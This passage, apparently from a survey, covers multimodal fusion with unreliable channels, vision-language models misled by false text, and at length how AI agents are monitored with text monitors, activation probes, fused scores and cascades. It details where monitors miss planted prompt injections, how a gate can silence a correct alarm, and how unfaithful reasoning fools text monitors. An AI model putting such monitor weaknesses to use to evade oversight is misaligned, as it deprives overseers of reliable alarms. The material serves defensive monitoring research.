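The argument fails when two channels share a fault. Yang and colleagues assume that this is rare, particularly for sensors that aren't coupled, and leave perturbations of several channels to future work. But one of the two depth maps in their driving data comes from a pair of cameras, so glare could spoil both it and the camera image. If those two then agreed with each other but not with the lidar, the gate might discard the lidar, the only reliable channel. The motion channel in the kitchen videos also comes from the same video as the images.

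Channels fail together far more often when their failures share a cause. If three channels fail independently, each in 1% of cases, two or more fail together in about 0.03% of cases. If two of them depend on one camera that fails in 1% of cases, that rate rises to at least 1%. A shared fault can also produce matching errors in two channels, which independent faults tend not to do.

If a system has only two channels and they give estimates of 10 and 5 metres, at least one is wrong, but the system needs outside information to tell which, such as how often each channel fails. If the first channel fails in 1% of cases and the second in 4%, independently of each other, the second is wrong in about 80% of disagreements. But someone who wants to mislead the system can target the channel with the better record, and the system will then be more likely to trust the false estimate.

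Misleading news is even harder to detect by comparing the two experts in the stock-return study. The fusion expert's prediction should differ from the factors expert's whenever the news matters, so a difference could come from a useful headline or a misleading one.

Disagreement between two channels can still serve as an alarm, because a system can refuse a request or call a person without knowing which channel is wrong. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement this way for language models that also accept images. The method compares a model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together, and treats an abnormal relation among the three as a sign of a harmful input. An honest mistake in a caption could presumably trigger the alarm too.

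Comparing channels can also expose one that is normal in itself but belongs to a different case. Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction*, studied systems that search a list of candidates for the one that matches two given channels, such as the chest X-ray that belongs with a set of laboratory results and an ECG. An existing method, Symile, scores each candidate by multiplying the three representations together, so one wrong channel distorts the whole score. In a synthetic test where one of the two given channels always came from another sample, Symile found the right candidate 33% of the time. Adding a gate that compares each candidate with each given channel, and replaces a poorly matching channel with a neutral stand-in, raised this to 87%.

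The candidate serves as the third point of comparison here, because the correct candidate still matches the intact clue. On real medical data without deliberate swaps, the gains were smaller, from 45.6% to 46.7% for X-rays and from 65.7% to 68.2% for protein measurements. On the protein data, a gate with fixed weights for each channel scored 64.5%, worse than using no gate.

### Newer defences

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to make each channel harder to corrupt, which also helps systems with only two channels. *RLBind* (2025) does this for LanguageBind, a model that represents images, video, sound and thermal pictures in one space shared with text. It reports that LanguageBind's accuracy on images fell from 74.1% to 2.8% when every pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. Training on perturbed images raised that 2.8% to 28.5%, a large improvement, though the model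 still failed on most perturbed images. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.4%. Nearly all of the gain on perturbed images came from this training, and aligning the images with text contributed less than one point.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a finding that adversarial training on one channel can make a model more vulnerable through the others. This may be because the model comes to rely more on the unprotected channels, much as changing the split in Kim and Ghosh's example moves the error from one source to the other. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) therefore measures how sharply small changes to each channel raise the error, and trains the model to reduce and balance these sensitivities.

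Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) proves one for systems that combine the separate predictions of two channels. The reasoning is easiest to follow when only the first channel changes. Let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be the amounts by which each predictor scores the right answer above its closest rival, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights. The combined lead is $w_1\xi_1 + w_2\xi_2$. If a disturbance of size $\delta$ can reduce $\xi_1$ by at most $\tau_1\delta$, the answer cannot change as long as

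$$\delta < \frac{w_1\xi_1 + w_2\xi_2}{w_1\tau_1}$$

With leads of 2 and 3, $\tau_1 = 4$ and equal weights, the system withstands any disturbance smaller than 1.25. Lowering the first channel's weight, $w_1$, to 0.2 raises this limit to 3.5. But this calculation holds the weights fixed. If a gate uses the first channel to set the weights, the disturbance can also raise $w_1$, and the guarantee fails unless the designer restricts how fast the gate can respond.

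### Text that contradicts an image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and text, combine the two inside a language model without an explicit gate. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on questions about images, each accompanied by a description that matched the image, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Every prompt warned that the text might be wrong. On questions about everyday photographs, contradicting text lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, from 79% to 29%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall.

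Another task for the models was to identify the brand behind a website from a screenshot and the page's code. The operator of a fraudulent site writes that code and can put another company's name in it. When the code contained a misleading name, the open model Molmo-7B fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 89%.

These results suggest that many models simply trust text more than images. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, show that this need not be the reason. They measured how strongly four small open models preferred one answer to another given only the text, only the image, or neither, and used these measurements to predict the preference given both:

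$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's, $\pi_0$ is the preference without any evidence, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the changes that the text and the image each produce alone. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for all questions in a dataset. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth.

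Qwen3.5-4B gives text about two thirds of the weight it gives images. But on pictures of real-world scenes, the text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, because the model can read the answer directly from a sentence but has to interpret a picture. The text's overall influence was therefore 1.94 times the image's. On scanned documents, the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong, and the image had slightly more influence overall.

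Barua and colleagues also let the weight on text vary with the strength of the image evidence. This improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points, so strong image evidence apparently doesn't make these models discount the text. Blurring the image or scrambling the words shifts the answer, but only because damaged inputs provide weaker evidence, so a false but fluent description keeps its full influence.

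How models respond to visible damage also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a chart and a report that supported different answers, and made one or the other harder to read. All six open models that they scored by answer probabilities moved away from a degraded chart more than from a degraded report. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash did the same in their written answers. With arithmetic problems, five of the six open models did the opposite.

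False text can also be part of the image. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on identifying where a photograph was taken. When signs were edited to name a place on another continent, the median error grew from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of answers were within 50 kilometres of the false place. Unrelated words also increased the errors, though by less, so some of the effect came from the text not fitting the scene.

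Size was no protection. The larger of two Qwen3-VL models was better on the original photographs and worse on those with false signs.

Ignoring signs altogether would be a poor solution. The models averaged 47.1 with the original signs, 37.7 with the signs erased and 29.9 with false signs, on an accuracy scale where 100 is a perfect answer and every 138 kilometres of error halves the score. Given these averages, a model that ignored all signs would score higher only if more than 55% of them were false.

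### Instructions, checks and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to rely on the image. Deng and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which included matching, contradicting and irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy on everyday photographs.

| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, contradicting text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, matching text | Qwen2-VL-7B, contradicting text | Qwen2-VL-7B, matching text |
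|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 92.3% | 50.8% | 92.8% |
| Told to focus on the image | 34.3% | 92.3% | 54.8% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 71.3% | 87.6% | 82.7% | 87.0% |

Fine-tuning works much better, but the models then make less use of correct text. If all text either matches or contradicts the image, fine-tuning is a net benefit for LLaVA-NeXT when more than about 10% of the text is false, and for Qwen2-VL when more than about 15% is. The benefit carried over to identifying brands. It was smaller on math problems with diagrams, where LLaVA-NeXT hardly improved.

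Warnings also had mixed results in a later study by Li and colleagues, who tested one on two of their 20 models. The warning raised the share of false signs that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 14% to 49%, but did not make its location estimates more accurate. It reduced the number of conflicts that GPT-4o-mini detected.

*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) compared how often models notice a false claim with how often it misleads them. The 13 models rejected a false description 85% of the time when they only had to check it against the image, but they got 32% of tasks wrong when the same description accompanied the task. Telling the models to consider the image first lowered this error rate to 26%. Almost all of the improvement came from cases where the model had rejected the description in the separate check. The error rate fell from 28% to 20% in those cases, but stayed at about 59% where the model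 had failed to reject it.

A designer could use the separate check to delete any description that fails it, much as the drone system drops failed sensors before fusion. Whether this helps depends on how often the check rejects true descriptions. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tests a different approach, in which one call to the model describes the image and a second call answers from that description, the text and the question. If the first call never receives the text, misleading words can't affect its description, just as they can't affect an image-only predictor, but the second call still has to weigh the description against the text.

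Accuracy alone can exaggerate how well an instruction works, because a model may give the answer that matches the image without relying on the image. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the image after a correct answer and checked whether the answer changed with it. They tested three small models on four benchmarks. When the models were told to follow the image, at least a quarter of their correct answers failed this test in 9 of the 12 combinations. When they were told to follow the text, the share that failed was always less than a quarter.

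Adding a new word to the model's vocabulary for each channel, and training only the numbers that represent that word, gave better control. Training a larger set of added parameters for each channel gave the strongest control. Either method lets a user choose which source the model follows, but the user must already know which one is wrong.

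## Monitoring AI agents with text and activations combined in one score

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account. A monitor of an agent can usually read both the text that the agent receives and writes and the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing that text. These two inputs are usually less independent than a photograph and its caption, which come from different sources and so can be wrong separately. Monitors that combine text and activations in one score mostly use fixed weights. A gate might do better, but raising an alarm differs from forecasting in ways that make a gate riskier.

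### What the monitor reads

The text includes the user's request, the results that tools return, the agent's actions and, in many models, the reasoning written before each action. A text monitor is usually a classifier or a second language model that turns this text into a harm score. The reasoning is useful because models that exploit a flaw in their training or follow planted instructions often write this out explicitly, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). This may not last because, for example, training that penalizes long reasoning could remove the revealing steps.

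An activation probe is much simpler. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine them, such as averaging. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

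### No new information, but easier to use

For a given model, the text determines the activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, expresses the consequence in terms of mutual information. If $O$ is everything the model has read, $A$ the activations and $Y$ the outcome to predict, then

$$I(Y;A\mid O)=0$$

The activations add no information about the outcome beyond what the text provides, because anyone with the text and a copy of the model could recompute them. The exception is when a text monitor receives less of the input than the model did, for instance because it has no access to a confidential system prompt.

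Activations can still make the information much easier to use. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, but finding them takes a lot of work. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared ways of predicting whether reasoning models would give unsafe answers. Reasoning that didn't match the final answer often misled both text monitors and people, and a linear probe on the activations consistently did better. In preliminary tests on one harmfulness benchmark, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also found that probes beat much larger language models used as monitors.

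In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested on four models how much monitoring depends on having the original activations. One task was to detect whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer to a moral question. Each monitor was a small add-on that read the model's stored computations. Some monitors had the original computations, and others had those from a rerun in which the same words appeared in a different format or after an added system prompt. The monitors' *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original computations and 0.95 to 0.97 with the reruns. Paraphrasing the text lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.91.

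Running the same words through the model again could therefore recover most of what these monitors used. The original computations often helped more when paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. But all the monitors read activations, so the experiment doesn't show how well a text monitor would have done.

The text monitor and the probe share a source, so a misleading tool result reaches both. For a mixture, this matters more than the small differences in AUROC. The two fail separately mainly because they process the input differently. Unfaithful reasoning may cause only the text monitor to fail, while an update to the model can make the probe's weights obsolete without affecting the text monitor.

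### A fixed sum that works

The strongest evidence for combining the two comes from Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information about weapons from a model. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and then combined pairs of monitors by a weighted average of their log-odds:

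$$z = \alpha z_{\text{probe}} + (1-\alpha) z_{\text{text}}$$

The combination of a probe and a text classifier let through fewer harmful answers than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers helped much less. The probe's and text classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, even though a text classifier had labeled the probe's training data.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ on the test data, which inflates the result. But equal weights did almost as well, as they often do in economic forecasting, so the choice of $\alpha$ can't explain much of the gain. The version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45, and applies the weighted sum only to exchanges the probe has already selected. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

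### Four comparisons of text, activations and both

Gao compared a text monitor, an activation monitor and a joint monitor in each of four settings:

- *High-stakes inputs*: recognizing requests where a lot is at stake. The text monitor uses only the words in the request.
- *Refusals*: predicting, before a small Llama model writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. The text monitor also uses three forecasts from a larger language model.
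- *Prompt injection*: predicting whether an agent will carry out instructions that someone has planted in a tool result. The agent works in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing this. The text monitor again includes forecasts from a larger model.
- *Failed web tasks*: predicting whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software.

The table gives detection rates at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. The false-alarm rates measured in the test are in brackets.

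| | Text | Activations | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.38 (0.3%) | 0.50 (1.0%) | 0.64 (0.7%) |
| Refusals | 0.61 (4.7%) | 0.72 (1.8%) | 0.72 (2.4%) |
| Prompt injection | 0.05 (2.7%) | 0.05 (0%) | 0.03 (0%) |
| Failed web tasks | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The joint monitor clearly beat both of its parts only on high-stakes inputs, where the text monitor had no forecasts from a larger model. At the looser threshold, intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate, the text monitor caught 67% of high-stakes inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. The joint monitor caught almost as many at the stricter threshold, with about a seventh of the false alarms.

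On refusals, activations performed better than text alone, but adding text to activations did not increase detections and slightly increased false alarms. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training set. With those requests removed, the detection rate was 0.62 for text, 0.71 for activations and 0.71 for both combined, so the overlap doesn't explain the advantage of activations.

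All three monitors caught almost no harmful cases in the prompt injection test, the setting closest to monitoring a real agent. Of the 38 cases with at least one harmful attempt, the text and activation monitors each caught two and the joint monitor caught one, so the difference between their detection rates of 0.05 and 0.03 is a single case. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and therefore calls the test insufficiently supported. A few more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion that the monitors missed most injections at this threshold.

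These results look surprising next to the AUROC values because an alarm's performance depends far more on the few harmless cases with the highest scores than on the overall ranking. A secondary activation monitor in the same setting had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts and caught none of the 38 cases. Suppose that 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only five harmless cases lies above all the harmful ones, so the monitor detects none of them.

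### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

A designer sets an alarm threshold by scoring cases known to be harmless. The highest of those scores is the strictest threshold this procedure can give. Gao wanted to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was at most 5%.

Suppose the highest of $m$ harmless scores is in fact too low a threshold, so that more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it. Then all $m$ calibration cases must have come from the lower 95% of the distribution. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is at most $0.95^m$. It has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

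$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

With 58 cases the probability is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048. A limit of 10% requires 29 cases, and a limit of 1% requires 299. A designer would need about 6,000 cases to certify a rate as low as the 0.05% in Anthropic's trial.

The web-task setting had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Using the highest of their scores as the threshold would have left up to a 31% chance of a false-alarm rate above 5%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold for any of the three monitors, at 5% or at 10%. Without a threshold, a monitor never raises an alarm, so its lack of false alarms is not a success.

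With more calibration cases, the threshold can be lower. The refusal setting had 372 cases, so the threshold could be the twelfth-highest score. The prompt-injection setting had 100, so it could be the second-highest. But extra cases can't help a monitor whose scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap at the top.

The cases must also be independent, and they must match the unit at which false alarms matter in practice. If a monitor checks ten steps of a harmless task and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. A thousand steps from 23 tasks count as only 23 independent cases. In the prompt-injection setting, the agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm for the case if any harmless attempt triggered the monitor.

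Even a properly certified threshold can fail when conditions change. In the prompt-injection setting, the joint monitor's threshold was meant to give 10% false alarms but gave 20% (15 of 75 cases). The text monitor also had 15 false alarms, and the activation monitor had 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The two sets involved different user tasks, which evidently raised the scores in both channels, so shifting weight from one channel to the other would not have helped much.

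At the 5% threshold, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms occurred in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% for those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

### No test of a gate that adapts

Gao's joint monitor learns one rule for combining the text and activation scores, using predictions on cases held out of the monitors' training, and applies that rule to every input. Because this late fusion is fixed, we can't tell from its results whether a gate could detect when the text or the activations had become unreliable. No published study appears to have tested such a gate with text and activation monitors of an AI agent.

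The closest design detects false statements by language models. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that internal states and written reasoning have different strengths. With one model, the best earlier method based on internal states reached an AUROC of 79.3 out of 100 on factual questions and 70.4 on mathematics, while a method that checked the written reasoning scored 63.9 and 76.6. If the kind of question determines which input is better, a gate could learn which one to favor.

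Song and colleagues' gate computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1 from the internal states and multiplies the representation of the reasoning by it. The whole system scored 84.0 and 79.2, better than either earlier method. They removed whole channels to see what each contributed, but they didn't remove the gate alone, replace it with a constant, or test a corrupted channel. Since $g$ depends only on the internal states, the gate can reduce the influence of bad reasoning but not of bad internal states.

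Other systems choose between several text monitors. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained five small monitors for different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and unauthorized actions by agents. A router selects which monitors examine each conversation. On familiar kinds of data, the system classified conversations as safe or unsafe with 89.2% accuracy, the same as the best single monitor. On data from new sources, its accuracy was up to 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best single monitor.

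If the router selects no monitor, the system labels the conversation safe, so one mistake by the router can leave the conversation unchecked by all five monitors. When Mo and colleagues kept the same five monitors but used a smaller router, accuracy on familiar data fell from 89.2% to 86.3%, below the 87.4% scored by a single monitor the same size as the smaller router.

Future tests of a gate should compare it with fixed weights chosen in advance. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied routers that choose which language model should answer a request, with the aim of reducing harmful answers. When the test contained new categories of request, a router choosing between two models gave 3.6 percentage points more harmful answers than the best fixed model, as identified from the test results. The router gave 0.7 points fewer than a fixed model chosen from training data, which is how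 a real user would have to choose. In at least 82% of the comparisons, it sent every request to the model that the fixed choice would have used. A gate between monitors could likewise end up acting as a fixed rule, and only a comparison with fixed weights would reveal this.

### How a gate can silence a correct alarm

Suppose an agent is about to carry out a planted instruction. The text monitor gives a harm score of 0.05, because the reasoning looks innocent, and the activation monitor gives 0.95. The gate has learned to rely on text for this kind of task and sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture is

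$$0.8\times0.05 + 0.2\times0.95 = 0.23$$

With a threshold of 0.5 there is no alarm. The activation monitor was right, and the gate has silenced it.

The text and activation monitors look for signs of harm in different places. A low score often means only that a monitor found no signs in its own channel, which is weak evidence that there is no harm. By contrast, two inflation forecasts estimate the same number, so if one model predicts 1% and another predicts 5%, choosing a value in between is often sensible because it limits the error.

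Suppose each monitor has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. An alarm is 12 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one (0.60/0.05). The absence of an alarm is 0.42 times as likely (0.40/0.95). If one monitor raises an alarm and the other doesn't, the odds of harm are still 12 × 0.42, or about 5 times what they were before monitoring. A mixture treats a low score as if it were as informative as a high one.

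Combining log-odds, as Anthropic's system does, changes the problem but doesn't remove it. The scores of 0.05 and 0.95 become −2.94 and 2.94, and the gate's weights combine them into a probability of 0.15. One monitor's score can now outweigh the other's if it is extreme enough, but a monitor with a weight of 0.2 would need a score above 0.99999 to outweigh the other's 0.05.

### Alarming on the higher score

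A simple alternative is to raise an alarm whenever either monitor's score is high enough. In the example, the higher score is 0.95, so the alarm goes off regardless of how a gate might have weighted the two scores.

The rule costs false alarms. If two independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of them goes off in a harmless case is

$$1-0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

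or 9.75%. To bring this back to 5%, each monitor needs a stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. Monitors that read the same text will probably share some false alarms, so the actual rate will lie somewhere between 5% and 9.75% if the designer leaves the thresholds alone.

The scores must also be on the same scale. The driving system MoME did badly when it kept only the most confident expert's output because its experts' scores were on different scales. A designer can avoid this by converting each score into the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. For example, a probe score of 0.7 and a text score of 0.9 might both correspond to 1%. The smaller of the two shares then becomes the combined score. Setting the threshold for this score on a separate group of harmless cases accounts for any overlap in false alarms. A 5% limit on false alarms again requires at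 least 59 cases.

The rule is weaker than a sum when both monitors give moderately high scores. Suppose each score is four times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones. If the monitors are independent, the two scores together raise the odds of harm by a factor of 16, but a rule that uses only the higher score counts only a factor of 4. Such cases may be why the fixed sum worked so well for Cunningham and colleagues. A system can use both rules, raising an alarm if either score is extreme or their sum is high, provided that the designer calibrates the combined rule as a whole.

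### Rare harm and scarce labels

Harmful cases are rare in ordinary use, which limits what any of these rules can achieve. For example, the same two independent monitors, each with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, might screen 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors raise an alarm | 36 | 250 |
| Only one does | 48 | 9,490 |
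| Neither does | 16 | 90,160 |

When both monitors flag a request, it is harmful about one time in eight, compared with about one in 200 when only one does. But almost half of the harmful requests set off only one monitor, so a system that ignores disagreements misses them.

The gate could in principle learn which monitor to trust for requests in the middle row. It would need labelled examples from that row, and collecting 48 harmful ones at this rate means checking the 9,538 requests on which the monitors disagree. Individual probes seem to need fewer examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few harmful ones can be enough. But a probe only has to separate harmful from harmless cases, while the gate has to learn which monitor is right when one of them misses a harmful case.

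Training a gate on ordinary traffic could even make it favour the worse monitor. The method from the stock-return study gives more weight to the expert with the smaller squared error. Suppose one monitor always outputs 0, and another outputs 0.1 for harmless requests and 0.9 for harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the average squared error is 0.001 for the first monitor and 0.01 for the second. Unless the gate can already recognize harmful requests, it will favour the first, which never flags anything. The news-only model in that study had a similar advantage.

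Giving harmful examples as much total weight in training as harmless ones corrects this. The average errors become 0.5 and 0.01. But the gate then depends heavily on which harmful examples the designer collected. If most of them are obvious from the text, the gate will learn to trust the text monitor.

Language models can label data more cheaply than people, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains its activation monitors on such labels. But a language model that reads the text may make the same mistakes as the text monitor, and its labels would then train a gate to give the activations less weight exactly where the text is misleading.

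A gate that sees only the monitors' two scores would probably be at a disadvantage, judging from related work on predicting when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a version that used the classifier's internal state and one that used only its score. The score-only version caught fewer of the harmful items the classifier had missed. In one set of tests, the paper also compared a single probe for all verdicts with separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The separate probes had a higher average AUROC in every comparison, by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

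### A minimum weight for each channel

A designer could stop the gate from ignoring a monitor by guaranteeing each one a minimum weight. If the monitor that detects harm outputs $s$, the other outputs $r$, and the threshold is $\theta$, the alarm goes off only if the first monitor's weight is at least

$$w_{\min} = \frac{\theta-r}{s-r}$$

With scores of 0.95 and 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, the minimum weight is 0.5. Guaranteeing both monitors that weight would fix their weights at 0.5 each, so the gate could not adjust them. With a threshold of 0.2, the minimum weight falls to 0.17, and the gate can vary the weights within limits. Whether such a low threshold is practical depends on how harmless cases score.

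The same formula applies when the high score is wrong. If a model update breaks the probe so that it outputs 0.95 for every request, a guaranteed weight of 0.17 and a threshold of 0.2 will trigger an alarm on every harmless request with a text score of 0.05. When only one score is high, the mixture can't separate correct alarms from false ones, because the two scores are identical in both cases. Triggering an alarm based on the higher score has the same weakness.

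A broken channel is easier to recognize over many requests than from one. If a probe that normally raises an alarm on 5% of traffic suddenly does so on 60%, either it has failed, which is more likely, or the traffic has changed. The designer can then recalibrate the probe or switch it off temporarily. This takes longer than a gate's decision on a single input, but the system doesn't have to judge from one request whether a high score is a fault or a real detection. A probe that fails to raise alarms is harder to notice, because harmful requests are too rare to affect its alarm rate much. Regular tests with known harmful examples would reveal this failure.

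### Passing disagreements to a person

When the two monitors disagree, the system can also refer the request to a person. In the example above, it could block the 286 requests that both monitors flag and send the 9,538 disagreements for review, which would take about 318 hours at two minutes each. Lowering each monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the harmless disagreements from 9,490 to about 990, or 33 hours of review, but the monitors would also detect less harm.

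Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that to take over from an AI system, a person must understand the situation well enough to recognize an error and have the time and authority to act on it. Giving someone the responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. With one harmful request among 200 disagreements, a reviewer could easily get used to approving everything.

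An alarm from the activation monitor alone is especially hard to review. The text looks harmless, so the text monitor did not flag it, and the probe gives a score without an explanation. A person who reads only the text may therefore miss the same problem. It would help to show the reviewer which step of the task raised the score, along with similar past cases and their outcomes. The reviewer could also pause the task and check what the next action would do, which is often easier to judge than whether the agent's reasoning is honest.

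## Monitoring in stages, where a cheap monitor decides what a costly one sees

Running a large text monitor on every request is expensive, and having people review every disagreement between two monitors is slower still. Developers often use a *cascade* instead. An activation probe scores every request, and only those with uncertain or suspicious scores go on to a slower language model. If $q$ is the share of requests that go on, the average cost per request is

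$$c_{\text{probe}} + q\,c_{\text{text}}$$

The probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that forwards 5% of requests to the text monitor uses about a twentieth as much compute as running that monitor on every request. Despite using so little compute, the linear probes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

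The forwarding rule in a cascade is a kind of gate that determines, from the activations alone, whether the system computes the text monitor's score. A mixture's gate instead sets the weights for combining two scores that are both available.

### Forwarding the cases in the middle

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a cascade to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those seeking medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations that GPT-4o wrote, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and conversations about mental health.

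They compared six ways of turning a conversation's many token scores into one. Three used the average over all tokens, the highest score and the last token's score. A fourth averaged the scores in a sliding window and took the highest average. The other two took weighted averages, with weights from either the probe's own scores (softmax) or a separate learned function (attention). The plain average and the two weighted averages did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

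The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models, while using about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. This weakness matters less in a cascade, where a false alarm by the probe only leads to some extra computation, so the designer can set a much looser threshold and let the text monitor clear the harmless cases.

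McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores ranked closest to the median to a second monitor, and averaged the two monitors' scores for those. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending all of them, and took 2.5 times less computation. With monitors that beat the probe on their own, this approach typically used two to three times less computation for equal performance. Adding monitors weaker than the probe also improved its results, which suggests that they and the probe made different mistakes.

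The strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, gained no accuracy from the combination. The cascade used less compute but only came close to its performance. Averaging works best when the two scores are similarly good, as with economic forecasts, but the probe was clearly weaker. The probe also read the activations of the same model that served as the text monitor, so it may have added little new information.

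These tests differ from ordinary traffic in two ways that matter for a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, although those are the ones most likely to need a second look. They also made half of each dataset high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the median score belongs to a harmless request. Forwarding the middle 10% would then send the text monitor only harmless requests and leave out the most suspicious ones. For rare harms, a designer needs to forward the requests with high scores or use fixed thresholds.

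### Predicting whether a second look will help

A probe can also be confidently wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes, so the median rule did not forward it to the text monitor, which would have corrected the mistake. In another case, the rule forwarded a harmless report on a wrist scan that the probe had rated correctly, and the text monitor rated it incorrectly.

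Their alternative is to train a further probe to predict how much the text monitor would help:

$$v = P_{\text{text}}(y) - P_{\text{probe}}(y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and each $P$ is the probability a monitor gives it. For the wrist scan, the safety probe gave the correct label 0.95 and the text monitor gave it almost 0, so $v$ is −0.95. For the damaged car, $v$ is nearly 1. The training target compares the two monitors on known outcomes, much as the gate's target does in the stock-return study.

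With a strong text monitor and a limit of 35% on forwarded cases, the method raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the median rule. Part of the gain may come from better training data, because the new probe was trained on labelled examples from the same four datasets used for testing, whereas the safety probe was trained only on synthetic ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved a probe.

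Pona and colleagues also calibrate the forwarding threshold so that the share of forwarded cases stays within a budget with 90% confidence. This guarantee limits forwarding but doesn't ensure safety, since a system that forwarded nothing would satisfy it. A second version guarantees accuracy instead, but there may be no threshold that qualifies. Both guarantees hold only if future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The new probe reads the same activations as the safety probe, so an unfamiliar kind of request could cause errors in both.

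### The systems developers describe

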